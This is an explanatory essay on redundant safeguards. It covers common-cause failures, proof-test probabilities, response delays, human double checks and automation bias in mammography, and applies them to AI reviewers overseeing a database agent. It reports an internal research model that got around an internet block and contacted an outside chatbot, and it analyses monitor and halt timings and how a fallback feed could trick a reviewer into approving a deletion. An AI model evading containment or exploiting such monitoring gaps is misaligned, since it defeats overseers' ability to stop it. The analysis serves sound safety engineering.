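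Earlier installations had given little warning. Burke reports that the government said 68 similar devices had caused no problems, although according to Newsday one installed in Texas a few weeks earlier "also acted up". Even if all 68 had worked perfectly, that would have been weak evidence that the devices were safe. If one installation in fifty set off a flood, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no floods in 68 installations. A fault that requires three conditions at once can easily stay hidden through more installations than that.

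The FAA has since switched off the relevant broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices. That removes one known cause of a flood but leaves the shared network in place. Democratic senators asked for further safeguards before installation resumed, including independent validation, procedures for undoing a change and proof that the backup can take over. They argue in their letter that identifying the failed device doesn't explain why it failed (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA*, 2026).

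The running example has a similar weakness if both monitoring feeds use the same company network as the database. If the agent's change starts copying hundreds of millions of rows, the traffic could fill the network and delay both feeds, even though they run on separate servers in different cities. It might also delay the engineer's stop command.

### Losing the console along with the system

A status page or an administrator's console often runs on the system it reports on or controls, so the two can fail together. On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended from S3, the company's file storage service. In *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, AWS says that for the first two hours it could not update the status of individual services on its public health dashboard, because the console for editing the dashboard depended on S3.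 The dashboard kept showing green symbols, and AWS posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the page instead. It later changed the console to run in several regions.

Customers could at least see from their own failing websites that something was wrong. Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 was more serious because the engineers lost the tools they needed to repair the fault. Santosh Janardhan, then Facebook's head of infrastructure, described it in *More details about the October 4 outage*.

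During routine maintenance, Facebook engineers issued a command to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centers. A bug kept the program that audits such commands from blocking this one, and the command disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook's DNS servers, which sit in smaller facilities around the world, then lost contact with the data centers. Each DNS server was designed to stop announcing its location to the rest of the internet when it couldn't reach the data centers, because its own connection was probably bad. This works well when one site is cut off, since users are sent to another. But this time every site lost contact and withdrew at once, so nobody could find the DNS servers even though they were still running.

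The loss of DNS also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers normally used to investigate outages. Facebook's separate network for reaching its equipment when the main one was down failed too. The company had to send engineers to the data centers, where physical security slowed them down and the equipment was deliberately hard to modify. Facebook's services were unavailable for about six hours.

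Access problems also slowed the UK's recovery in 2023. The independent review found that a senior engineer had to travel to the site because the necessary restart could not be done remotely, and that the system's design then made it hard to verify the engineer's login.

Ordinary availability figures can hide this kind of dependence. Suppose a console works 99.9% of the time but goes down whenever the database it controls fails. An auditor who tests it on a random day will almost certainly find it working, even though engineers can never use it during a database failure. The console's failures therefore have to be independent of the emergency as well as of the other channels' failures.

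In the running example, the engineer's console might check passwords against a staff table in the live database. If the agent proposes to delete that table and both reviewers approve, the deletion also locks the engineer out of the console. Giving the console a separate room, screen and power supply would not prevent this. The console needs its own list of authorized users and its own route to the part of the system that can halt a change.

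### Whether to believe the second source

A backup source can be available and still be wrong. The value of agreement between two sources depends on where each gets its information, though designers often treat agreement as confirmation. Two feeds that copy the same database agree even when the database is wrong, so the second feed doesn't make the first more accurate, and an alarm for differences between them will never detect an error in the database.

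Copying also spreads deletions. In January 2023, the FAA halted departures across the US after its system for sending safety notices to pilots failed. WNYC reports that the agency traced the failure to contract workers who had deleted critical files. The FAA said at the time that the workers had been trying to correct the synchronization between the live database and its backup. A backup needs synchronization to be usable, but one that copies every change also copies the harmful ones. An older copy avoids some of these errors but is out of date.

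Many systems switch to a backup when the main source stops responding, but this does not protect them from a source that responds incorrectly. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's customer support site moved to a healthy region as planned but still relied on a service that held information about customers' accounts. AWS had designed the site to bypass that service if it failed to respond. Instead, the service returned invalid responses, the site accepted them, and legitimate customers could not open or view support cases until DynamoDB recovered.

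Switching to a backup source can also weaken security. Companies usually put their strictest controls on the main source, and may give the backup looser permissions or fewer checks so that it will work in an emergency. An attacker who can't alter the main source may be able to interrupt it and force everyone onto the weaker one. Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google demonstrated such an attack on web encryption in *This POODLE Bites* (2014). If a browser failed to connect with a modern encryption protocol, it would often try again with older ones, including SSL 3.0, which dated from 1996. An attacker on the network could make the modern attempts fail until the browser used SSL 3.0, and then exploit a flaw in it to recover private data such as login cookies.

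One remedy in that paper was for the browser to mark a second attempt as a fallback, so that a server able to use a newer protocol could refuse it. A similar label could help the two reviewers. If Reviewer A's main feed stops and the company substitutes a nightly export that any employee can edit, it should tell A that the data now comes from a less secure source. Otherwise someone could mark the orders table as unused in the export, interrupt the main feed and wait for A to approve the table's deletion. Reviewer B could still block the deletion, unless its fallback was the same export.

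The company could also limit what a fallback can authorize. It could let a reviewer use the nightly export to block a change, but never to approve one. It could limit an emergency console account to stopping changes, so that an intruder who stole the password could delay work but could not delete the orders table. Harmless changes would also have to wait whenever a main feed was down, and a company whose feeds failed often would soon be tempted to relax the rule.

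Janardhan accepted a similar tradeoff at Facebook, where strong physical and system security had lengthened the outage. Janardhan considered the security worthwhile because it protected the company against unauthorized access every day and slowed recovery only in a rare emergency. Loosening the controls on every emergency route would have made repairs faster but also made attacks easier.

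## Whether a backup works when needed, and in time

A standby channel sits idle most of the time, so it can break months before anyone needs it. The chance that it is broken in an emergency depends heavily on how often engineers test it.

### How long a fault stays hidden

The average probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard is already broken when a demand arrives at a random moment. Suppose a channel passes a test and then develops undetected faults at a constant rate of λ per hour. After t hours, the probability that it is broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small. Over a test interval of T hours, this probability climbs almost in a straight line from 0 to λT, so its average is:

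one channel ≈ λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the average probability of a channel failing when needed equals the share of time it is out of action. A channel with a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour fails about once in eleven years. If engineers test it once a year, it is broken without anyone knowing 4.4% of the time, or 16 days a year. Monthly tests reduce that to 0.37%.

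If two channels fail independently, the probability that both are broken at time t after the last test is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. Multiplying the two channels' averages, λT/2 each, would give only (λT)²/4. This is too low because both channels are more likely to be broken late in the interval. The difference is the variance term from Eckhardt and Lee's model, with the time since the last test in place of the difficulty of the input.

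Now let a fraction β of each channel's failures come from shared causes that break both at once. Each channel then fails by itself at a rate of (1−β)λ, and both fail together at a rate of βλ. The shared failures behave like those of a single channel, so exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, adds a single-channel term:

two channels ≈ ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With λ still at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the formulas give:

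| | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4% | 0.37% |
| Two channels, β = 0 | 0.26% | 0.002% |
| Two channels, β = 5% | 0.45% | 0.020% |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 0.65% | 0.038% |
| Two channels, β = 20% | 1.0% | 0.074% |

At a β of 10%, moving from yearly to monthly tests makes the pair 17 times less likely to fail on demand. The probability that both channels fail independently falls 144-fold, but the probability of a shared failure falls only twelvefold, so shared failures account for 68% of the total with yearly tests and 96% with monthly tests. However often engineers test, adding a second channel can't reduce the probability of failure by more than a factor of 1/β, or ten here.

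The formula assumes that engineers test both channels at the same time. *Effects of Proof Testing* (2023) also covers staggered tests, for example one channel in January and the other in July. The two channels are then never both at the end of their test intervals, and the independent term drops by three-eighths. Staggering also reveals shared failures sooner. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a shared failure caused by a sudden shock has lasted half a test interval on average when a test reveals it. If yearly tests are staggered, engineers test one channel or the other every six months, so the average falls from six months to three, as long as whoever finds one channel broken checks the other immediately. With a β of 10%, this lowers the pair's failure probability from 0.65% to 0.35% without extra tests.

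Frequent testing can lose most of its benefit if the test is incomplete, such as pressing the stop button to see whether a light turns red. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) puts the faults that such a test cannot find in a separate category, "residual" failures. Suppose a monthly test finds 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden until a full inspection every five years. A single channel is then broken about 2.5% of the time, seven times as much as with a complete monthly test.

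A run of passed tests is weak evidence about the failure rate λ. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, a channel will on average pass about eleven yearly tests before it fails one. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with a rate one-fifth as high, where the average wait for a failed test is about 56 years. They note that a site with 25 such components can expect a failed test roughly every second year. A company with only one emergency console cannot pool results in this way.

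Repairs can also leave a system unprotected. In another of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, hidden faults disable an independent pair of channels 0.003% of the time. If engineers switch off both channels for a month whenever either needs repair, the pair is unavailable for another 0.15% of the time, more than fifty times as much. They can avoid this risk by stopping the protected process during repairs. In the running example, the company would hold all changes while it repaired Reviewer B.

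### Where β comes from

Engineers usually begin with a generic β for the type of equipment and adjust it with a checklist. For a long time the oil and gas industry took its generic values from expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, tried to replace them with field data. They went through some 12,000 maintenance records from six installations, discussed the failures with operating staff, and sorted them into independent and shared. Four of their seven equipment groups show the pattern:

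| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, part of a shared event | Earlier β | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The new value is at least twice the old one in every group, which suggests that earlier reliability calculations for redundant equipment were too optimistic.

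The new values are still well below the raw counts. For instance, shared events account for 24% of the shutdown valve failures, but the suggested β is 12%. Some gap is expected because the β in the two-channel formula applies to one particular pair. An event that breaks three valves out of forty adds three to the count of shared failures, but in most pairs it doesn't break both valves.

An average β may not describe any real site well. Hauge and colleagues found no shared failures for some types of equipment at some installations, and an "excessive fraction" at others. Their checklist is meant to correct for this. It groups causes under design, environment, and operation and maintenance, and the user judges how relevant each cause is and how well the site defends against it. Weights then raise or lower the generic β. This makes the reasoning visible, but the scores are still matters of judgment,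 and two engineers could reasonably reach different numbers. With monthly tests, raising β from 5% to 20% nearly quadruples the pair's failure probability, so the result is about as uncertain as β itself.

These values come from valves and detectors, and there is no good reason to apply them to a pair of AI reviewers. The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful for software. A reviewer model stops working properly because somebody updates it, lets a password expire or changes the format of its feed, not because it corrodes. The risk therefore jumps at each change, and testing right after every change will catch more failures than the same number of tests spread evenly over the year.

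### Four delays

Even a working channel can act too late. Its response time has four parts:

- Detection runs from the start of the harmful action until something raises an alarm.
- Decision runs from the alarm until a person or program orders a response.
- Switchover is the time the order takes to reach the backup or the stopping mechanism and take effect there.
- Completion lasts until the harmful process has actually stopped or the backup is doing the full job.

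The sum has to be less than the time before harm, as in Sakharov's accounting for particle accelerators. That time starts at the harmful action, not at the alarm.

A company whose AI provider fails must detect the failure, decide to switch, make the switch and wait for the other provider to catch up. People often quote the time for only one of these steps. Salesforce's *Detecting OpenAI AI Provider Issues in Under 10 Minutes* describes a system that sends its own test queries to AI models so that it can spot a failing provider before the provider reports a problem. The ten minutes in the title cover only detection.

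Typical times for each step can also mislead. If each of four steps stays within its limit 95% of the time and the delays are independent, at least one step overruns nearly one time in five. In an emergency, the delays are probably not independent, since a congested network can slow both the alarm and the stop command.

This race doesn't affect reviewers who must approve a change before it runs. In the running example, it affects the engineer at the console, who has to stop a change that is already under way.

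### OpenAI's halt times

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives two 30-minute limits for responding to concerning activity found while monitoring its own models during research. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who "are expected to pause the activity" unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

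This is an instruction to people, not an automatic halt. If the alert and the teams each take their full half hour, an hour passes before anyone orders a pause. Neither limit includes the time before the monitoring surfaces the activity or the time to carry out the pause. Both limits are targets, so the real times could be shorter or longer.

On 20 September, an internal research model got around a block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection and acknowledgement were well inside the August limits, and about nine-tenths of the delay came afterwards.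 Anyone estimating the response time in advance would probably have allowed a few seconds for the shutdown. They should also have included the time for a manual stop, because the automatic shutdown was itself a standby channel that could be broken.

OpenAI's *Control Room* gave a much shorter figure in November. It describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the same figure. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a stored copy of the permissions, and OpenAI is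 trying to eliminate it.

The 35 seconds cover switchover but not detection, decision or completion. If people used both of the August half hours in full, the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. The monitoring can also pause a job directly, which would remove the human half hour. Stopping a model's output doesn't stop actions it has already started, so a database that has received a command to delete a table will carry on deleting it. Even with instant detection and decision, 35 seconds would have been too long for the nine-second wipe that Mallett reported.

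Control Room also deals with part of the hidden-fault problem. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Research stops, so people notice the fault before an emergency exposes it. The drawback is that a fault in one central system can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. OpenAI would still need to test Control Room with real halt orders, because this arrangement wouldn't reveal a fault if Control Room kept granting permissions but failed to carry out orders to stop.

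Outside developers get different protection depending on how they connect. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says the company can automatically stop some conversations but can only send alerts about others. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitoring to requests through its Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still run. The monitor reviews actions while the agent keeps working, so a stop may come too late to prevent an action. OpenAI advises developers to require human approval for consequential actions.

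### Verdicts on old data

Because OpenAI's cache can hold stale data, the software can act on a permission for up to 35 seconds after someone has withdrawn it. Reviewers also work from stale data when their feeds lag behind the database.

Suppose Reviewer A's feed refreshes every ten minutes and takes another minute to arrive. A then sees data between one and eleven minutes old, or six on average. If an idle table comes into use about once a day, at a random time, there is a 0.4% chance that it has come into use since the reading. If A approves the change and it then waits an hour and a half for Reviewer B, the chance rises to nearly 7%. One of AWS's DNS Enactors helped cause the October 2025 outage in a similar way, by acting on an out-of-date check.

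Stale data can also cause both reviewers to fail together. If both feeds refresh on the same schedule, both reviewers will wrongly see a table as idle in the same few minutes, even if the feeds share no equipment. The company could timestamp every reading, have reviewers refuse to approve anything based on data older than a set limit, and check the table's status again just before the change runs. The final check is the most useful because it can catch a table that came into use while the change was waiting for approval.

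### Too much work for the backup

A backup that works in a lightly loaded test may be too slow in an emergency, when it takes on the failed channel's work as well as its own. Suppose Reviewer A runs on two servers, each able to review 60 changes an hour. If each receives 36 an hour, both keep up. When one fails, the other receives 72, and its backlog grows by 12 an hour. Each server in a pair therefore has to run at less than half its capacity in normal times. Brooker worries that cost-cutters will remove this spare capacity.

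Response times suffer well before the backup reaches its limit. If changes arrive at random at a rate of a per hour, and a server reviews them at an average rate of s, with review times that vary randomly, the standard queueing formula gives:

average time to a verdict = 1/(s − a) hours

With s at 60, two servers that each receive 27 changes an hour take about 1.8 minutes per change. If one fails, the other receives all 54 and takes ten minutes per change. It can still handle the work, but any plan that depends on a verdict within two minutes no longer holds.

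Companies that rent their reviewer models have less control over whether a backup works in time. OpenAI reported that on 4 March 2026 an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced the capacity available for its models. For about 30 minutes, requests to several models were slow or failed. In December 2024, a new measurement system that OpenAI had rolled out to improve reliability disrupted all its services for more than four hours. When one provider fails, its customers may all switch to the same few rivals at once, so a fallback model that answered quickly in an earlier test could be overloaded when it is needed.

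An agent can overload its reviewers even when nothing is faulty. If it proposes 60 changes an hour and the reviewers can handle 50, the backlog reaches 80 after eight hours, and a new change waits more than an hour and a half. The company will then be tempted to automatically approve changes that have waited too long. A harmful change could then get through without review because the agent had submitted enough harmless ones ahead of it. Refusing changes that time out is safer but discards useful work. The company could instead cap the number of changes the agent may have waiting, which would limit the agent to the speed of its slower reviewer.

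## When the second reviewer is a person

When automatic reviewers disagree or fall behind, a company usually asks a person to decide. A person, unlike a pump or a program, knows there is another reviewer and may behave differently because of it.

Suppose the company in the running example also requires an engineer to sign off on changes to important tables. The engineer's screen shows that Reviewers A and B have approved the change, with the agent's own summary below. The two approvals suggest that nothing is wrong, and if the summary leaves out a deletion, the engineer is no more likely to notice it than the models were. The engineer may also read quickly because two reviewers have already checked the change, and the people who set up those reviewers may have tolerated a few misses because an engineer checks last. If the engineer and the agent's developers report to the same manager, who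 wants the change live by Friday, they all have the same reason to approve it.

### THERP's equations

Nuclear safety analysts have a standard way to put a number on this kind of influence. It comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook from Sandia National Laboratories. An analyst judges how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time, and picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has an equation for the probability that the second person errs if the first has erred. N is the second person's own error rate, and the last two columns assume that both people err 1% of the time:

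| Dependence | Second errs if first has | With N = 1% | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1+19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1+6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1+N)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the five equations are versions of a single formula. The probability that the second person errs after the first has erred is a + (1 − a)N, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. If both people have the same error rate, a equals the error correlation r from the two-channel formula, so an analyst who picks "moderate" is assuming a correlation of 0.14. Under this formula, there is also a limit to how much a more careful second person can help. At low dependence, cutting that person's error rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the joint rate only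 from 0.06% to 0.05%.

There is little evidence for the values of a. Yang and Park write that the values had no documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. The scale also starts at zero, but Herberger and Boring note that dependence can be negative, meaning that one error makes the next less likely.

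Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate a from data on students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. They are too rough to replace the old values. Each rests on one or two students who got both actions wrong, and every pair in the examples had at least one such student. A pair with none would have had an estimate of zero. The estimates also assume that a student unaffected by earlier mistakes would err once in a thousand times. Students got one of the actions wrong in a third of trials, and using that rate lowers one estimate from 53% to 30%.

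The data also concern successive actions by the same person, so they are limited evidence about two people. The estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, and this result may still apply to colleagues who work from the same summary.

### Nurses' double checks

In 2016, researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most drugs independently, meaning that the two nurses were not allowed to tell each other what they expected to find. The policy included a long explanation of this rule and a flow chart.

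Of the 3,563 doses that needed such a check, only 36 (1%) got an independent one. For 92.5%, the first nurse "primed" the second by sharing some of the details, and the remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. If the first nurse says "twelve milligrams", the second may confirm that the syringe holds that amount without working out whether it is the right dose.

The researchers then compared the nurses' actions with the patients' charts. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, other than in timing, as an error. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Each check took 6.4 minutes,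 and the checks cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year in nurses' time.

The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work, and it does not show that primed checks never help. When policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of doses, and those had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Almost all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, so checks may help more when somebody is unsure and wants an answer. But the doses that nurses chose to have checked may have differed from the rest in ways that the adjustment missed.

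In an earlier simulation with deliberate errors, researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double checking noticed the errors, compared with two of the 22 assigned to single checking. Double checking helped, but two-thirds of the pairs assigned to it still missed the errors.

### Two readers of the same mammogram

Breast screening provides much larger numbers. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader is "blinded" if the software hides the first reader's decision.

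In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded reading for 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted a recall, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they were blinded and 33.0% if they could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, blinding made almost no difference to the second reader's decision. Second readers therefore seem to have been swayed by their colleagues mainly when those colleagues wanted a recall.

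When the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision, slightly fewer women were recalled (3.96% instead of 4.16%), and more of the recalled women had cancer (22.1% instead of 20.6%). The cancer detection rate was about the same. Some of the difference must come from the screening centres, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded.

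A Dutch region alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded second reading, across about 87,000 screens. Blinding increased recalls there from 2.8% to 3.3%, and raised the share of cancers that screening caught from 76% to 83%. The two countries combine the readers' decisions differently. In the Dutch region either reader could recall a woman, so a second reader who repeated the first reader's recall did not change the outcome. In England disagreements go to arbitration, so when the second reader repeats a mistaken recall, the case can skip the arbitration that might have overturned it.

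The voting rules don't explain everything. Blinding raised Dutch recalls, so unblinded second readers must have been following their colleagues' decisions not to recall. Cooper and colleagues did not see this in England. Perhaps readers are more reluctant to contradict a colleague when their disagreement alone will send a woman to hospital.

Two readers who cannot see each other's decisions still miss many of the same cancers. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screens for about two years. Of the 866 cancers diagnosed, the first reader had found 616, or 71%. The second reader caught 82 of the 250 that the first had missed, or 33%. If the second reader was as good as the first and their misses were independent, that share should also have been 71%. The gap corresponds to an error correlation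 of about 0.5, which is THERP's "high" dependence.

That figure is probably too high as a measure of how similarly the readers judged, because some of the cancers must have been invisible on the image or not yet there. But a patient is no better off if two readers miss a cancer because of the image. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these are inputs on which almost every reader fails. Keeping readers apart doesn't help with them, though a different kind of scan might.

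### AI as one of the readers

An AI system can join screening by replacing one of the two readers, by sorting mammograms according to risk, or by marking suspicious areas for a radiologist. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes all three and warns that sorting may change how radiologists judge mammograms when they know that a pile contains more cancers.

The largest trial, MASAI, combined sorting and marking. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for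 double reading, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance. Earlier results showed 44% less reading work, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

For many women, one radiologist with AI can replace two without it. MASAI does not show how independent the radiologist was of the AI, because an accurate AI can improve the combined result even if the radiologist always follows it, including when it is wrong.

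Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women. They could see the first reader's marks, which came at random from either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists. In half the cases, they also learned whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist.

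The final decisions were worse when the AI read first, with 85.2% of cancers found, compared with 90.7% when a radiologist read first. The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists, partly because the researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists at finding cancers. But the second readers deferred less to the AI than to a colleague. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a colleague. Telling them who had read first raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

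Most of this extra scrutiny went into dismissing the AI's false alarms, but the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Across both kinds of first reader, they dismissed 49% of false alarms but found only 38% of the cancers the first reader had missed. Nothing on the screen points the second reader to a missed cancer, as a mark does for a false alarm.

### When the AI is wrong

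Experiments show that wrong suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The ratings did not come from a real AI system, and users would probably soon stop trusting one that was wrong in 30% of cases.

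In a later experiment, published in July 2026, Yan Chen and colleagues used a commercial AI system and the mistakes it actually made. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the results. Ten readers read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. They had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images a little less closely when using AI.

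This drop measures the additional dependence that comes from seeing the AI's output, not how hard the cancers are to see, because the same people read the same images both times. If an AI misses 10% of cancers, then at these rates the AI and the reader both miss 2.9% of all cancers when the reader works without seeing the AI's output, and 6.1% when the reader sees it first. The experiment was small, though, and the readers always worked without AI first, so other changes between the two rounds may have contributed to the drop.

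False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. The readers recalled fewer healthy women with the AI's false prompts on screen than without AI. English second readers, by contrast, had followed their colleagues' alarms but not their reassurances. Radiologists may know from experience that AI marks too much, and so trust an unmarked image more than they should.

AI support can still help on average because the AI is usually right. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent more time looking at real lesions. If an AI finds 90% of cancers, a 32-point drop in the readers' detection rate on the other 10% lowers the overall rate by 3.2 points. Readers make up for that if they find 3.6 points more of the cancers that the AI marks. AI can therefore improve a screening programme overall while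 making its radiologists a much weaker backup for the AI's mistakes.

Doctors may also defer less in ordinary work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which software could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers took this as strong evidence against copying, but it would not rule out copying on the few occasions when the chatbot was wrong.

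Explanations reduce deference to AI but don't eliminate it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which readers were given manipulated AI advice. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, cut junior readers' rate of biased decisions from 41.7% to 20.0%. Senior readers still erred in about one in six manipulated cases. The article also suggests that readers record their own impression before they see the AI's. That amounts to blinding, and the engineer in the running example could do the same by giving a verdict before the screen shows what A and B decided. This would take longer, and the engineer would need to see the actual commands as well as the agent's summary.

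### Expecting someone else to catch it

Coolen and colleagues could not be sure that their radiologists would have read the same way without the "safety net" of a second reader. People try less hard when they believe that others will make up for it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Two reviewers can each relax somewhat and still miss fewer harmful changes together than one working alone. If a lone reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes and the two reviewers' misses are independent, the pair does worse only when each misses more than 32%. With an error correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 17%.

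Scott Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. Each new guard might be a traitor who could disable the rest. Guards may also shirk because, unlike machine parts, they know about each other. Managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the argument at length.

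Sagan's example of the last problem is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. Managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, at first wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had stiffened both rings. Others blame pressure to launch on time, or a culture that had come to accept known risks, but Sagan argues that neither explains why the managers dropped their objection that night.

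To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends on that assumption. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, the chance that at least one guard succeeds changes a great deal:

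| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the multiplying versions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that a handful of guards is useless. Larger forces also have advantages that Sagan left out. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and a site needs enough people to require two at every critical task. But Bunn also added problems caused by rapid hiring, such as tired guards and hurried background checks.

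Other replies questioned the comparison with machines. Ghaffarzadegan summarizes one by Apostolakis, who doubted that guards count as redundant parts, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found that traitors could make hiring more guards backfire, while shirking mainly wasted effort and made the traitor problem worse. The simulation takes its assumptions from Sagan, so it doesn't test whether they are true. Bunn noted that there were no public data on the strength of these effects and suggested measuring them in mock attacks.

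For two reviewers with a veto, shirking is probably a smaller danger than correlated errors. The mammography readers had an error correlation of about 0.5 and still found 13% more cancers together than the first reader did alone.

### Pay, access and the choice of questions

A company may hire an outside reviewer because its own staff share a manager or because the law requires it. But an outsider who depends on the company for money or information can still make the same mistakes as the staff.

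Payment matters most when the reviewer hopes to be hired again. An auditor whose contract is up for renewal has a reason to overlook the same problems as the manager who signs the contract. Financial ties don't prove that a result is wrong. Sossavi and colleagues' study lists Hera-MI, which makes the AI in the study, among its authors' affiliations, but the main result was unfavourable to the company's product. Readers can reasonably give such a result more weight than a favourable one from the same team.

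Limited access can cause human reviewers to fail together. Suppose a company's logs leave out 10% of harmful changes, and two auditors each independently miss 20% of those the logs include. Together they miss 13.6% of all harmful changes. Hiring more auditors won't uncover the 10% that the logs leave out, but sampling directly from the database's record of executed commands could.

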